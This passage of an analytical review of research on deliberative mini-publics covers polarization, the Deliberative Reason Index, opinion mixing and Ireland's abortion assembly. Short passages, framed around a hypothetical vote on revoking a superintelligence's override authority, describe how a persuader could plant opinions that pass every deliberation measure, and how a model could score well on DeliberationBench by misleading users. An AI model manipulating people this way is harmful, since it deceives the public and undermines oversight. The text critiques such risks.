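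| Score on a quiz about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People who watched the film learned a few facts but did not change their opinions. The event clearly shifted opinion on exports, cash payments and social spending, and had a borderline effect on opinion about oversight. The researchers asked their final questions by telephone weeks after the event, so its good mood is unlikely to account for the shifts.

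Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, rather than information, produced these effects, which goes a little further than the experiment allows. The people at the event also learned more than the film's other viewers, as the quiz shows, and they could question experts for two days. A fair test of discussion alone would give another group the same two days with the same experts but no small-group discussions. The experiment does show that half an hour of balanced information, which the film-only group watched with no prospect of a debate, is a poor substitute for the whole event.

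One result suggests that participants did not simply defer to the experts. The standard advice of the International Monetary Fund was to save most of such a windfall, and members of the Tanzanian elite, surveyed separately, were also keener on saving than the public was. Before the event, the participants wanted to spend the money, and they still wanted to spend it afterwards. If they had merely been taking their opinions from authority, they would probably have shifted on this question too.

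### Arguments or company?

None of these experiments distinguishes participants who were persuaded by a neighbour's argument from those who gave in to social pressure. Doing so requires looking at what people said to one another, as Westwood (2015) did in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*. The study examined an online deliberative poll held in January 2004, before the American presidential primaries. The 264 participants, in fifteen groups, talked for five hours by voice chat, without seeing each other. Westwood used fourteen human coders to help classify 2,332 statements by how well the speaker had justified them and whether the speaker was addressing one person or the whole group.

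People gave at least some justification in 89 per cent of the statements they addressed to someone in particular, compared with 69 per cent of statements to the group. On each of the four issues Westwood could analyse fully (Iraq, farm subsidies, free trade and protectionism), every justified statement a person received from a more liberal participant was associated with a shift in that person's opinion of between 0.2 and 0.35 points towards the liberal side of a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative participants were associated with shifts in the conservative direction on three of the issues, but only of 0.1 points or less.

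Participants whose scores rose on a 31-question knowledge test were no more likely to change their opinions than those whose scores did not. In earlier deliberative polls, however, the people who ended up knowing the most had changed their opinions the most. Westwood suggests that those polls often dealt with obscure subjects, on which people arrive knowing little and form their opinions as they learn. In contrast, most Americans already had a view on Iraq by 2004.

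This suggests that reasons move people, but Westwood did not randomly assign arguments to participants. People who sound undecided may attract more of them. A participant who starts at the conservative end of the scale also hears mostly from people more liberal than they are, and is likely to score nearer the middle on a second survey even without any discussion. Westwood controlled for how far each person started from the group's median opinion, but controlled for which side they started on only roughly, through their party. A good argument can also come with social pressure. Someone who is named in front of fifteen people and courteously told why they are wrong is given a reason, but is also put in an awkward position. It would help to know whether people's opinions came to fit their reasons, and Niemeyer, in *How Deliberation Happens*, describes a way to measure how far citizens reason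 together.

The Tanzanian experiment tested conformity more directly. The researchers formed the 25 discussion groups at random, so some began more favourable than others to cash payments, for example. If people conform, a member of a favourable group should have ended up keener on cash than someone with the same starting opinion in a less favourable group. Sandefur and colleagues found no sign of this on any of the four topics discussed. Participants also did not move towards the initial opinions of the men in their group, or of its richer or better-educated members.

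However, the estimates are imprecise. On cash payments, the data are compatible with anything from no influence to people moving more than half a point for each point by which the rest of their group differed from them. The groups also changed membership halfway through the event, so any one majority had less time to influence people.

A facilitator's own opinions had almost no effect on what participants thought afterwards, and this result is firmer because its margin of error is small. But Sandefur and colleagues cite an earlier study of public discussions about oil revenue in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the group leaders' views largely drove the outcome. In Tanzania, the facilitators had instructions to encourage everyone to speak and to keep their own opinions to themselves.

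Comparisons between groups at the same event can reveal only the pressure that differs between them. If the whole event encourages people to see generosity as admirable and suspicion as rude, that pressure affects every group, and randomly assigning participants to groups won't expose it. Comparing participants with people who stayed at home won't isolate it either, because that comparison measures the effect of the whole event.

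### Do groups talk themselves into extremes?

The best-known criticism of group discussion is the "law of group polarization", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2002. It holds that after discussion, members of a group tend to hold a more extreme version of the opinion they already leaned towards. Moderately feminist women become more strongly feminist after talking to each other, and French citizens who are suspicious of American intentions become more suspicious.

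Sunstein gives two reasons for this. People want the others to think well of them, so they adjust towards what seems to be the dominant view. A group that leans one way also produces more arguments on that side, and its members, hearing mostly those, reasonably become more confident. Only the wish for approval is conformity in the ordinary sense. Someone persuaded by a lopsided set of arguments is responding to reasons, but hasn't heard the main arguments on the other side, so their opinion still isn't a considered one. If both mechanisms are as general as Sunstein believes, an organiser might do better to skip the discussion and take the median of people's initial opinions.

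In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 citizens of Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups became more alike, and the gap between the two cities grew.

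The experiment is good evidence about like-minded people, but mini-publics are designed to avoid like-minded groups. Landemore and Mercier go further and argue that conversations among like-minded people are not deliberation, which in their sense requires weighing arguments for and against. This defence is too easy, because the definition doesn't help an organiser tell whether the people in a particular room are weighing arguments or reinforcing each other's views.

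Landemore and Mercier's psychological argument is more useful. They hold that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others. People look mainly for support for their own case, so they are poor at finding its faults, but they are fairly good at finding faults in somebody else's. In a group with mixed views, this bias divides the work, because each side finds its own best arguments and tests the other's. In a like-minded group, everyone looks for arguments on the same side and nobody tests them. The same people could therefore reason well in a mixed group and badly in a like-minded one.

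Groups in deliberative polls do not polarize consistently, which counts against treating polarization as a law. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They counted each group's opinion on each issue as one case, for a total of 2,601. A group polarized if its average opinion moved towards the end of the scale it was nearer at the start. This happened in 45 per cent of cases, so moving towards the middle, or past it, was slightly more common. The average movement was only about two hundredths of the scale.

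The researchers checked for two other distortions. Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60 per cent of cases, but again only slightly. Groups moved towards the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members a little less than half the time. The average participant moved by a fifth of the scale, so these results were not due to people keeping their initial opinions.

Luskin and colleagues infer from these figures that participants were mostly weighing arguments. They reason that social pressure should push groups towards agreement and towards the nearer extreme far more often than not. Weighing arguments has no such built-in direction. It corrects distortions people bring from outside, which can have made their opinions either too extreme or too lukewarm, so groups should move each way about half the time, as they did.

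The figures are enough to show that polarization is not a general law, but they are weaker evidence that participants were weighing arguments. Random error in the first survey will make some groups look more extreme than they are, and those groups will tend to look more moderate in the second survey whatever happens in between. A bias affecting the whole event could also go unnoticed. If a slanted booklet pushed every group to the left, the groups that began on the left would count as polarizing and those that began on the right as moderating, and the two could cancel out. The slight growth in agreement is ambiguous too, because people may converge after hearing the same good arguments or because they dislike standing out.

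### Which safeguards matter?

The Boulder experiment and the deliberative polls produced such different results that the design of the event probably matters a good deal. Luskin and colleagues point to several features that are normal in deliberative polls and rarer elsewhere. Participants are selected at random, answer privately and don't have to reach a joint verdict. They are also assigned to groups at random, so most groups contain real disagreement. During discussion, moderators discourage votes, shows of hands and even statements such as "I prefer this policy", but welcome claims about what a policy would do and whether that would be good.

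When a group has to agree, its members have a motive to back whichever view is gaining ground. A vote by raised hands shows undecided members where the majority is before they have finished thinking, and someone who has declared a preference in public may find it embarrassing to drop it. Moderators can draw out arguments that a majority would prefer to skip.

Luskin and colleagues admit that there is little systematic research on what particular features do, and their own data can't show it because all 21 events had nearly the same design. The comparison with Colorado doesn't isolate the effect of mixed membership either, because the like-minded groups in that one experiment are compared with deliberative polls that also had briefing material, expert panels and a different kind of recruitment. Luskin and colleagues list a Finnish experiment on like-minded groups by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä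 (2015) among the studies whose results broadly match their own. If like-minded people can also deliberate without polarizing, mixed membership cannot be the only thing that prevents polarization. Similarly, no one can say whether neutral facilitators, private answers or the reshuffling of groups kept conformity down in Tanzania.

Reviews of the wider research have found no consistent pattern. Landemore and Mercier quote the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who in 2008 called the findings on deliberation's effects "mixed or inconclusive". Mixed results would be expected if the outcome depends on how people organise the discussion and researchers average across good and bad methods.

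An organiser could easily learn more by telling half the groups in one event to agree on a recommendation and the other half that they need not, with everything else the same. If private questionnaire answers converged more in the first half, the difference would be a fair measure of the effect of having to agree. The result would matter most for citizens' assemblies, whose members must agree on joint recommendations and so lack one of the protections of deliberative polls. A body asked whether to revoke a superintelligence's override authority would be in a similar position, because it would have to answer yes or no. It could still forbid straw votes and have its members answer once, separately and in secret, though the case for this rests more on common sense than on experiments.

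## How can a considered change be told from a mere change?

Niemeyer doesn't accept a change of opinion at a mini-public as a sign of good deliberation, because a like-minded group that talks itself into an extreme position has changed its opinions too. Researchers have instead looked for patterns in what people say or answer that real thinking would produce but pressure or a passing mood would not.

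The Discourse Quality Index, a widely used scheme, scores transcripts on how well speakers justify their positions and how much respect they show for other people's. It would identify a hostile discussion, but not a courteous one in which nobody absorbs what the others say. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found something similar in groups of five language models. Across 1,980 discussions of topics from real citizens' assemblies, the models deliberated about as well as people do, but their conclusions fit their reasons only slightly better afterwards. Most other measures use questionnaire answers.

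### Do people's conclusions fit their reasons?

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely people's agreement on the relevant considerations matches their agreement on what to do. Before and after the event, participants rate about 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a few policies. In the Queensland jury on the Bloomfield Track, one statement was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging the coral reefs, and another was that the road gave quick access to remote areas. The policies ranged from closing the track to surfacing it with bitumen.

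The researcher then takes every possible pair of participants and works out two correlations, one between their ratings of the statements and one between their rankings of the policies. Each runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The gap between the two correlations is the pair's inconsistency. As Flechtner writes the formula, it comes to

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs)

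A group with no gaps scores 1. An average gap of 0.5 gives a score of 0, which is roughly what random answers would produce.

Suppose Anna's first choice is to close the track, followed by leaving it alone, laying gravel and laying bitumen. Ben puts closure last but ranks the other three in the same order. Their ranks differ by 3, 1, 1 and 1 places. With four options, the correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences, which here gives 1 − 12/10 = −0.2. If their ratings of the statements correlate at −0.1, the gap between the two correlations is 0.1 and the pair scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Anna and Ben are a consistent pair because they disagree about as much over the reasons as over the road.

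Carla ranks the options exactly as Ben does, so her ranking also correlates with Anna's at −0.2. But she and Anna agree on most of the statements, and their ratings correlate at 0.7. The gap between the two correlations is 0.9, which gives the pair a score of −0.8. Either one of them hasn't worked out what her own views imply for the options, or they disagree about something the statements don't cover. Ben's and Carla's rankings are identical, so they correlate at 1. If their ratings correlate at 0.5, their gap is 0.5. The average gap among the three people is then 0.5, and the group's DRI is 0.

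The Queensland jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed more about the considerations than about the road. Niemeyer attributes this to misleading claims by both environmental and development campaigners, which influenced the jurors less as they deliberated. The score rose in 16 of 19 forums and fell in three, with an average gain of about 0.14. Eleven of the gains were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-sided test.

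Only two of the studies had control groups. In Uppsala, two deliberating groups gained 0.19 and 0.24, while the controls fell by 0.12. In an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing, the jurors rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and the controls from 0.43 to 0.45. Both comparisons favour deliberation, but the genome jurors finished only 0.02 above the controls. The twenty Uppsala controls, who only answered the questionnaire twice, moved by nearly as much as the average forum. A single forum's score is therefore noisy, and the pattern across all 19 is better evidence than any one of them.

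Niemeyer finds that the most important feature of a forum's design is group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare people to reason together. The table gives the average published change at each of the five levels.

| Level | What happens at the start | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no introduction | 1 | −0.13 |
| 2 | Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
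| 3 | Organisers brief members on how to deliberate | 4 | +0.13 |
| 4 | Members work out their own rules for discussion | 10 | +0.20 |
| 5 | As level 4, plus mental training such as mindfulness | 1 | +0.24 |

The extra effort seemed to help most on complex issues. Longer events did no better simply for being longer.

*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) added three Swiss forums on climate protection, bringing the total to 22 forums and 427 people. The average gain was large, at 0.89 standard deviations, but the forums varied widely. Fourteen had significant gains and one had a significant fall. Another five had gains and two had falls that were not significant.

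They then looked for combinations of features that the successful forums shared. Ordinary citizens did well when the question was simple and their answer had a large effect on the decision. They also did well in long forums with thorough group building, no vote and little influence on the decision. Scores improved little or not at all when people with a personal stake in the issue had a large influence on the decision, or when a short event without group building ended in a vote. In the Italian town of Valsamoggia, an improvised vote led participants to take sides and defend fixed positions.

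These combinations are suggestive at best. Six features that a forum either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, and there were only 22 forums. As Veri and Niemeyer acknowledge, none of them combined a vote with group building. The benefit in the table could therefore come partly from not voting, and the harm they attribute to voting partly from the lack of group building. This matters for a body deciding on a revocation, which could have group building but would have to vote.

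The index is good at catching one kind of conformity, since someone who gives in to the group on the policy but keeps their old reasons will lower the score. But if everyone comes to give the same answers to every question, each correlation is 1, each gap is 0, and the score is perfect. Niemeyer concedes that conformity on both reasons and policies would raise the index, but replies that people answered in private and that even pairs who kept disagreeing became more consistent. That is a fair defence of these particular forums, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the index.

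The software package *deliberr*, which calculates the index, includes a test that partly addresses this problem (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026). The test breaks the links between considerations and preferences thousands of times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. If it did this by giving each person's ranking to somebody else, it would expose a group whose members all gave identical answers, because the swap would change nothing. But two hostile camps that had each memorized a full set of answers would still pass. Members of the same camp would agree on everything and members of opposite camps on nothing, which the index counts as perfect consistency.

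The index also can't show whether people adjusted their conclusions to fit their reasons or the other way round. A man who has already decided against the road can raise the score by talking himself into worrying about erosion. The score can even rise because members leave. In one forum on climate change, the firmest sceptics walked out once they realised they would not prevail, and Niemeyer reports that the group's reasoning then improved.

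### Who changed places with whom?

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose a measure that ignores reasons altogether. Opinion mixing is the extent to which deliberation changes participants' order relative to one another on a scale of opinion. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, usually written τ (tau). For every pair of participants, the researcher checks whether the person who was higher on the scale before the event is still higher afterwards. Then

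τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) ÷ all pairs

τ is 1 if nobody overtakes anybody, about 0 if the second answers are unrelated to the first, and −1 if the order reverses completely. A lower τ means more reordering.

Four people might start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they end at 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 respectively, all six pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. If they instead end at 6.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 3.5, only the middle two people keep their order relative to each other, so τ is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. A researcher who looked only at the average and spread of the final opinions would see no difference between the two cases. But in the first, everyone has moved halfway towards the middle, as people might if they were compromising to be agreeable, while in the second, the strongest opponent and the strongest supporter have changed sides.

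Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The first, in 2022, had 6,342 participants from 32 countries and was about bullying and safety in virtual worlds. The second, in 2023, had 1,529 participants from four countries and was about generative AI. The organisers randomly assigned people to take part or to join a control group.

In 2022 the typical τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and it was lower for participants on 69 of the 71 questions. In 2023 the figures were 0.327 and 0.385, with participants lower on 41 of 44. The researchers conclude that people reconsidered their positions. The direction of the effect is very consistent, but the effect is small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 65 pairs in every 100 kept their order, and a τ of 0.248 means that about 62 did. Among controls, who only answered the same survey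 twice, about 35 pairs in 100 swapped order, and the deliberative event added only two or three more.

The spread of opinions also gives some evidence against simple conformity. In 2022 the controls drew slightly closer together on all but two questions, apparently just from answering twice. The participants moved further apart on 28 of the 71 questions, which is hard to explain if they were mainly trying to fit in. The pattern was weaker in 2023, when participants moved apart on only four of the 44.

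Neither a low nor a high τ reliably shows whether a change of opinion was considered. People who answered the second survey at random would produce a lot of mixing, and so a low τ, which means Converse's non-attitudes could be mistaken for reconsideration. A manipulator who told each person whatever was most likely to move them would also produce a lot of mixing. But if everybody learns that foreign aid costs far less than they thought and moves two points in its favour, their order stays the same and τ is high, even though the change is a considered one.

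To find out what changed participants' opinions, the researchers studied a third event, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. It had no control group, but they could match the transcripts of 116 small groups to survey answers. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements on support for the proposal, justification and novelty. When the average statement in a group was one step more favourable on a three-step scale (oppose, neutral, support), the group's average opinion moved about 1.6 points further in favour on a scale from 0 to 10. The link was stronger in groups that justified their statements better. Novel arguments made no clear difference.

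The link also held for people who had said nothing on the topic, so it can't be explained only by people announcing that they had already changed their minds. Goyal and colleagues see the result as a sign that people pick out well-reasoned arguments. The data don't support that reading, because "justification" here meant that a speaker offered examples or anecdotes, and a misleading anecdote would count as much as a fair one. The estimate for novelty is also so imprecise that its effect could be nearly as large as that of justification. The finding doesn't rule out social pressure either, since hearing many supportive statements puts pressure on a group's quieter members as well as giving them reasons.

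### Knowledge, and a shared picture of the choice

A simpler test is whether people learned anything. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compared quiz scores from six deliberative polls in Texas, New Haven, Australia and Britain. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 22 percentage points. A quiz can identify participants who learned nothing, but it can't show whether the others heard both sides, since the Danes who learned only the facts that suited their view of the euro also became better informed.

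List and colleagues were more interested in whether participants had come to see the choice in the same way. They judged this by how many people's rankings fitted a single line, the single-peaked pattern that became more common in New Haven when people discussed tax sharing. When rankings don't fit a single line, majority preferences can form a circle. Suppose a third of the public ranks three power sources coal, gas, wind, another third gas, wind, coal, and the rest wind, coal, gas. Majorities then prefer coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal.

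Now suppose that discussion leads everyone to see the options as points on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, with gas in the middle. Supporters of wind then have a reason to prefer gas to coal, and their ranking becomes wind, gas, coal. All the rankings are now single-peaked, and gas beats each rival by two to one, although nobody has changed their first choice.

In nine deliberative polls covering 13 issues, the share of participants whose rankings of the options fitted a single shared dimension rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 13 points on the ten less familiar issues and hardly changed on the three that the public had already debated at length (the British monarchy, an Australian republic and the New Haven airport). Participants did not generally converge on a first choice, and if anything their favourites became slightly more varied, but they had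 a clearer idea of what they disagreed about.

As in New Haven, participants may only have copied the ordering that politicians use, which List and colleagues call cue-taking. To check for this, the researchers divided participants by how much they knew at the end. The share rose by 15 points among the better informed and by 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed. But the people who learn most from a weekend of briefings are probably also the ones who most adopt the speakers' way of ordering the options.

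A more serious weakness is that someone who can convince the public that a particular option belongs in the middle can make that option win, and the rankings will be perfectly single-peaked whichever option it is. In the energy example, if people had come to see coal as the middle option, the supporters of gas would have put coal second and coal would have won. With wind in the middle, wind would have won.

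The measure is useless for a yes-or-no question, because any ranking of two options fits on a line. The DRI also becomes crude, because two people's rankings of two options can only be identical or opposite. To use either measure, a mini-public on revocation would need its members to rank more options, such as keeping the override authority, narrowing it, suspending it for a year or ending it.

### Why not ask the participants?

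If people knew when and how they had changed their minds, an organiser could ask them. *Awareness of opinion change* (2024) tests whether they do, using two Finnish mini-publics, one of 135 people on nuclear power and one of 207 on immigration. Afterwards, participants said how far they agreed that their position had changed. The study compares those replies with the change in their answers to eight questions on nuclear energy or 14 on immigration.

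People's reports of whether their position had changed matched their actual changes poorly. Those who switched sides on a question had some idea that they had changed, but even then the link was weak to moderate. People who had become more extreme were more likely than others to say that their position had not changed. The results were similar whether groups had to write a joint statement or vote in secret, and whether they were mixed or like-minded.

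Part of the mismatch may come from the surveys. If answers vary somewhat at random, some of the recorded changes never happened, and participants had nothing to notice. Someone who arrived opposed to immigration and left more strongly opposed could also reasonably say their position hadn't changed. In addition, the mini-publics had no influence on policy, and people may remember a change of mind better when something depends on it. Even so, an organiser can't rely on participants to report whether they changed their minds, let alone why. The finding also weakens the Queensland evidence, which relied partly on jurors' own accounts of what had changed their minds.

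### How a planted opinion would score

Suppose someone wanted to plant an opinion in a mini-public and knew how researchers would examine the result. They could raise participants' knowledge by teaching them true facts. They could raise the DRI by supplying considerations along with the conclusion that followed from them, and make the rankings single-peaked by offering a simple line on which to arrange the options. Using different arguments on different people would produce opinion mixing, and enough good examples would make the transcripts look well justified. The participants would sincerely deny that anyone had manipulated them. If the planter kept supplying arguments after the event, the opinion might even last longer than the ones people formed in Dallas.

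All these measures are limited because they describe the opinions people end up with or the way they talk, and a manipulator can shape both. *DeliberationBench* (2026) is another example. It uses the opinion shifts in deliberative polls as a standard for judging how language models influence their users, so a model that moved people in the same direction by selective or misleading means could do well on it.

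Niemeyer considers a related danger, that participants might raise their DRI by unconsciously adopting a framework from the experts. He thinks this is unlikely because the framework would have to be extremely comprehensive and persuasive to win over people with diverse perspectives. This is a reasonable reply for a panel of human experts, but it offers no reassurance about a superintelligence, which would by definition be far more persuasive than any expert.

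The measures are more useful for raising doubts than for removing them. Flechtner treats the DRI as part of a necessary but not sufficient test of whether a group deliberates. If a mini-public's members learned nothing, and their conclusions fitted their reasons no better than chance, an organiser would have good grounds to distrust the result. If the group did well on every measure, the organiser would still need to know who had supplied the facts and which arguments nobody had raised. One could then put the missing arguments to the participants and see whether they kept their opinions, but only if somebody outside the manipulator's influence knew what was missing.

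## What did Ireland's assemblies show?

Ireland offers the closest real precedent for the hypothetical revocation. In 1983 Irish voters added a commitment to their constitution, and a generation later many people wanted to remove it. Before the referendum on removing it, 99 people chosen by lot studied the question over five weekends.

The commitment was the Eighth Amendment, which acknowledged "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*). In practice it banned nearly all abortions. Parliament could not lift the ban by itself, because only a referendum can change the Irish constitution. A simple majority of voters could repeal the amendment, just as an earlier majority had approved it. An override authority, by contrast, would bind voters as well as parliament.

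The government convened the assembly under political pressure, not as a neutral test of whether the public had really changed its mind. *‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) describes a minority government under pressure from opinion polls and the United Nations Human Rights Committee. The government also needed the support of Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament who had made the issue a condition of joining the coalition.

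### Five weekends on one article

A market research company recruited the members by knocking on doors, with quotas for sex, age, social class and region. It turned away anyone who had campaigned on one of the assembly's topics or intended to. Members received no fee, and attendance was patchy. Only 76 came to the first meeting, and 24 new people joined during the five weekends to fill gaps. Members sat at tables of seven or eight, each with a facilitator, and changed tables after every weekend.

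Mary Laffoy, the Supreme Court judge who chaired the assembly, explained its procedure to a committee of the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament. The members began in November 2016 with the history of the amendment and the existing law. The second and third weekends covered subjects the members had asked about, including rape, fatal foetal abnormalities and the Irish women who travelled to Britain for abortions. The fourth weekend opened with the legal consequences of keeping, changing or removing the article. The members then heard the stories of six women affected by the amendment and questioned 17 campaigning and representative groups. Laffoy had planned to finish there, but added a fifth weekend in April 2017 to avoid rushing the drafting and the votes.

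She chose the 25 experts for their impartiality and knowledge, except on ethics, where members heard both a pro-life and a pro-choice case. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions, and the staff drew a random sample for the members to discuss.

The members then voted in secret on four ballots, each depending on the result of the one before. On the first, 87 per cent voted against keeping the article in full. On the second, 56 per cent voted to replace or amend it rather than delete it. On the third, members voted by 51 to 38 for a new clause giving parliament explicit power to make law on abortion, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. On the last, they voted on when abortion should be lawful. 99 per cent supported it where there was a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life, 89 per cent after rape, 72 per cent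 for socio-economic reasons, and 64 per cent with no restriction as to reasons.

These percentages leave out members who preferred not to give an opinion. Evelyn Mahon (2017), in *Citizens’ Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared*, counted 52 votes for no restriction, just under 60 per cent of everyone who voted. She also noticed that the members drew fine distinctions. Ten said that a serious risk to the woman's health should never be a ground for abortion, and 18 said the same of a risk to her health when the ballot left out the word "serious". The members had themselves expanded the ballot from eight grounds before the final weekend to 13 by the Sunday morning, and the socio-economic ground was one of their additions.

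Two experts seem to have changed what the members recommended. The Irish Times' *The Citizens' Assembly* reports that the members voted to replace the article rather than delete it because the barrister Brian Murray told them that deletion would not necessarily lead to a more liberal law. It also reports that the law lecturer Tom O'Malley described the difficulties of dealing with rape in the courts, where a case took 645 days on average to be heard. A law that allowed abortion only after rape would therefore have been hard to operate, and the members leaned towards a broader one partly for that reason. If this is right, they were responding to reasons, as a considered opinion requires. But the account is a journalist's reconstruction, and nobody surveyed the members on these choices before and after the two men spoke.

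### What the members thought at the start

Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, surveyed the members at the start and end of each weekend. They had to agree their questions with the chair and her staff, who did not allow questions about abortion until the third weekend. From then on, members said how far they agreed that the constitutional position on abortion should remain as it was. The table gives the results, and its rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding and a few missing answers.

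| Survey | For change | Undecided | Against change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third weekend, Saturday | 62% | 28% | 9% |
| Third weekend, Sunday | 74% | 14% | 11% |
| Fourth weekend, Saturday | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Fourth weekend, Sunday | 79% | 15% | 4% |
| Fifth weekend, Saturday | 77% | 9% | 11% |
| Fifth weekend, Sunday | 86% | 5% | 6% |

The undecided members changed their views most, and nearly all of them moved in a liberal direction. Among the 74 people who answered both the first and last of these surveys, the shift was larger than chance would easily produce. Members without a university degree changed their minds more than graduates, but those who rated their own knowledge as low did not change more than the others.

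Most of the movement towards changing the law came before the members heard the women's stories. Support for change had already reached 84 per cent that Saturday morning, on the fourth weekend, and was slightly lower the next day. The stories may have hardened opinions, since the share who felt strongly that the law should change rose from 48 to 56 per cent over the same two days. But these are differences of a few people in a group of about 85, too small to show what effect the stories had. Members may have been following the majority when support rose over the last weekend. The results of the early ballots determined what came next, so by the final survey the members knew how heavily the others had voted against keeping the article.

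There was no control group. Some members might have become more liberal anyway, given how much the country was talking about abortion that winter. The surveys also missed the first two weekends, when members with little prior knowledge probably learned fastest.

The more serious problem is who agreed to take part. In a national telephone poll during the same period, 23 per cent said they would vote against removing the amendment, compared with the 9 per cent of members who opposed change. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if 23 per cent of the public were opposed, a random draw of 89 people would include eight or fewer opponents about once in a thousand tries. Wording may explain part of the gap, because the poll asked about removing the "right to life of an unborn child", which sounds more drastic than changing a constitutional position. Two weekends of briefing could also have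 won over some opponents before they were asked their views.

To get around this, Farrell and colleagues had asked the members from the first morning whether the constitution in general should change. Answers to this question correlated fairly closely with views on abortion. About half of both the members and the public agreed, but only 5 per cent of members disagreed, compared with 22 per cent of the public, and many more members than ordinary voters were undecided. This suggests that the assembly started with too few opponents of change and too many undecided people, rather than too many supporters.

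Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives chose not to take part. Recruiters told people that they would be discussing abortion, at a time when the press was heavily covering the campaign to repeal the amendment. People who felt that most of the country disagreed with them may not have wanted to spend five weekends defending their view. The ban on campaigners may have discouraged others. This is plausible, but it remains a guess, because nobody interviewed the people who turned recruiters down at the door.

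Opponents of abortion called the assembly unrepresentative at the time, mainly because it was small and had no members from 11 counties. They would have done better to ask how many members agreed with them, since any group of 99 will leave some counties out. In the winter of 2017–18, after the abortion votes, recruiters brought in seven members without following the rules for random selection, which cast doubt on several close votes about how to run referendums.

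### A filter, or a message to politicians?

On 25 May 2018, Irish voters chose by 66 per cent to 34, on a turnout of 64 per cent, to remove the Eighth Amendment and give parliament the power to legislate on abortion. They knew that the government planned to allow abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks. Ireland's admirers often present the result as proof that the assembly had worked out what the public would think. *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, calls the match between the assembly's 64 per cent and the voters' 66 per cent "a striking correlation".

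The match is partly accidental because the two votes were on different questions. In the assembly, 64 per cent supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, whereas the referendum was on whether to lift the constitutional ban. The assembly had voted 87 to 13 to lift the ban, so its support was 21 points higher than the country's. That gap is about what one would expect from a group that had too few opponents at the start.

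A majority for change also existed before the members had finished their work, and probably before they met. In an exit poll at the February 2016 general election, voters' average answer was 6.07 on a scale from 0 (a total ban) to 10 (abortion freely available). In the telephone poll of early 2017, 38 per cent of the sample would have voted to remove the amendment, and 39 per cent did not know or would not say. Among people who took a side, 62 per cent were for removal. That share averaged 65 per cent in thirteen later polls and was 66 per cent in the referendum. If the assembly's recommendations had changed many people's minds, it should have risen more after April 2017.

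The assembly's own verdict on the ban didn't depend on deliberation either, at least after the second weekend. Even if every member who was undecided that Saturday morning had ended up opposing change, a majority would still have supported it.

So it seems likely that the assembly mostly confirmed and publicised an existing majority. This was still useful, because Irish politicians had avoided the subject for decades and journalists had expected its members to allow abortion only after rape or for fatal foetal abnormalities. Farrell told The Irish Times that the assembly had shown politicians how liberal the public had become. About 70 per cent of the members of parliament eventually supported unrestricted abortion in the first 12 weeks.

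The view that the assembly acted as a filter has more support on the details of the law. Fewer than half of the voters in the 2016 exit poll placed themselves at 7 or above, so it isn't clear that a majority already wanted abortion on request. The members reached that position after learning why a narrower law would be hard to run, and the voters then accepted it. The assembly may have found something the public would agree to on reflection but had not yet thought about. This is uncertain because nobody had surveyed the members or the public on that exact question beforehand.

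People who knew a lot about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes in 2018. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the assembly's work informed the electorate. That may be so, but people who already wanted repeal also had more reason to follow an assembly that was recommending it.

The polls were at least as good a guide as the assembly to whether the Irish had really changed their minds. They showed a stable majority for more than two years, through a hard-fought campaign. Random answers of the kind Converse found can't explain a lead of that size, because they would have pulled the result towards a tie. The majority also had a visible cause in the slow turnover of generations, which suggests that it was not a passing mood. According to Farrell, the average middle-aged person in 2015 was more liberal than a young voter had been in 1992. However, the assembly's 80 hours of work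 are better evidence that people had heard the case on both sides, which the polls could not show.

### The trial run of 2011

The abortion assembly had no comparison groups, but its forerunner, We the Citizens, did. A group of political scientists held this weekend assembly in June 2011, during Ireland's financial crisis. Farrell, O'Malley and Suiter (2012), in *Deliberative Democracy in Action Irish-Style*, say they wanted to show politicians that the method worked. They also chose subjects on which opinion was divided or unsettled, because they were most likely to find changes there. The pilot therefore shows how far Irish opinions could move under favourable conditions rather than how far they usually move.

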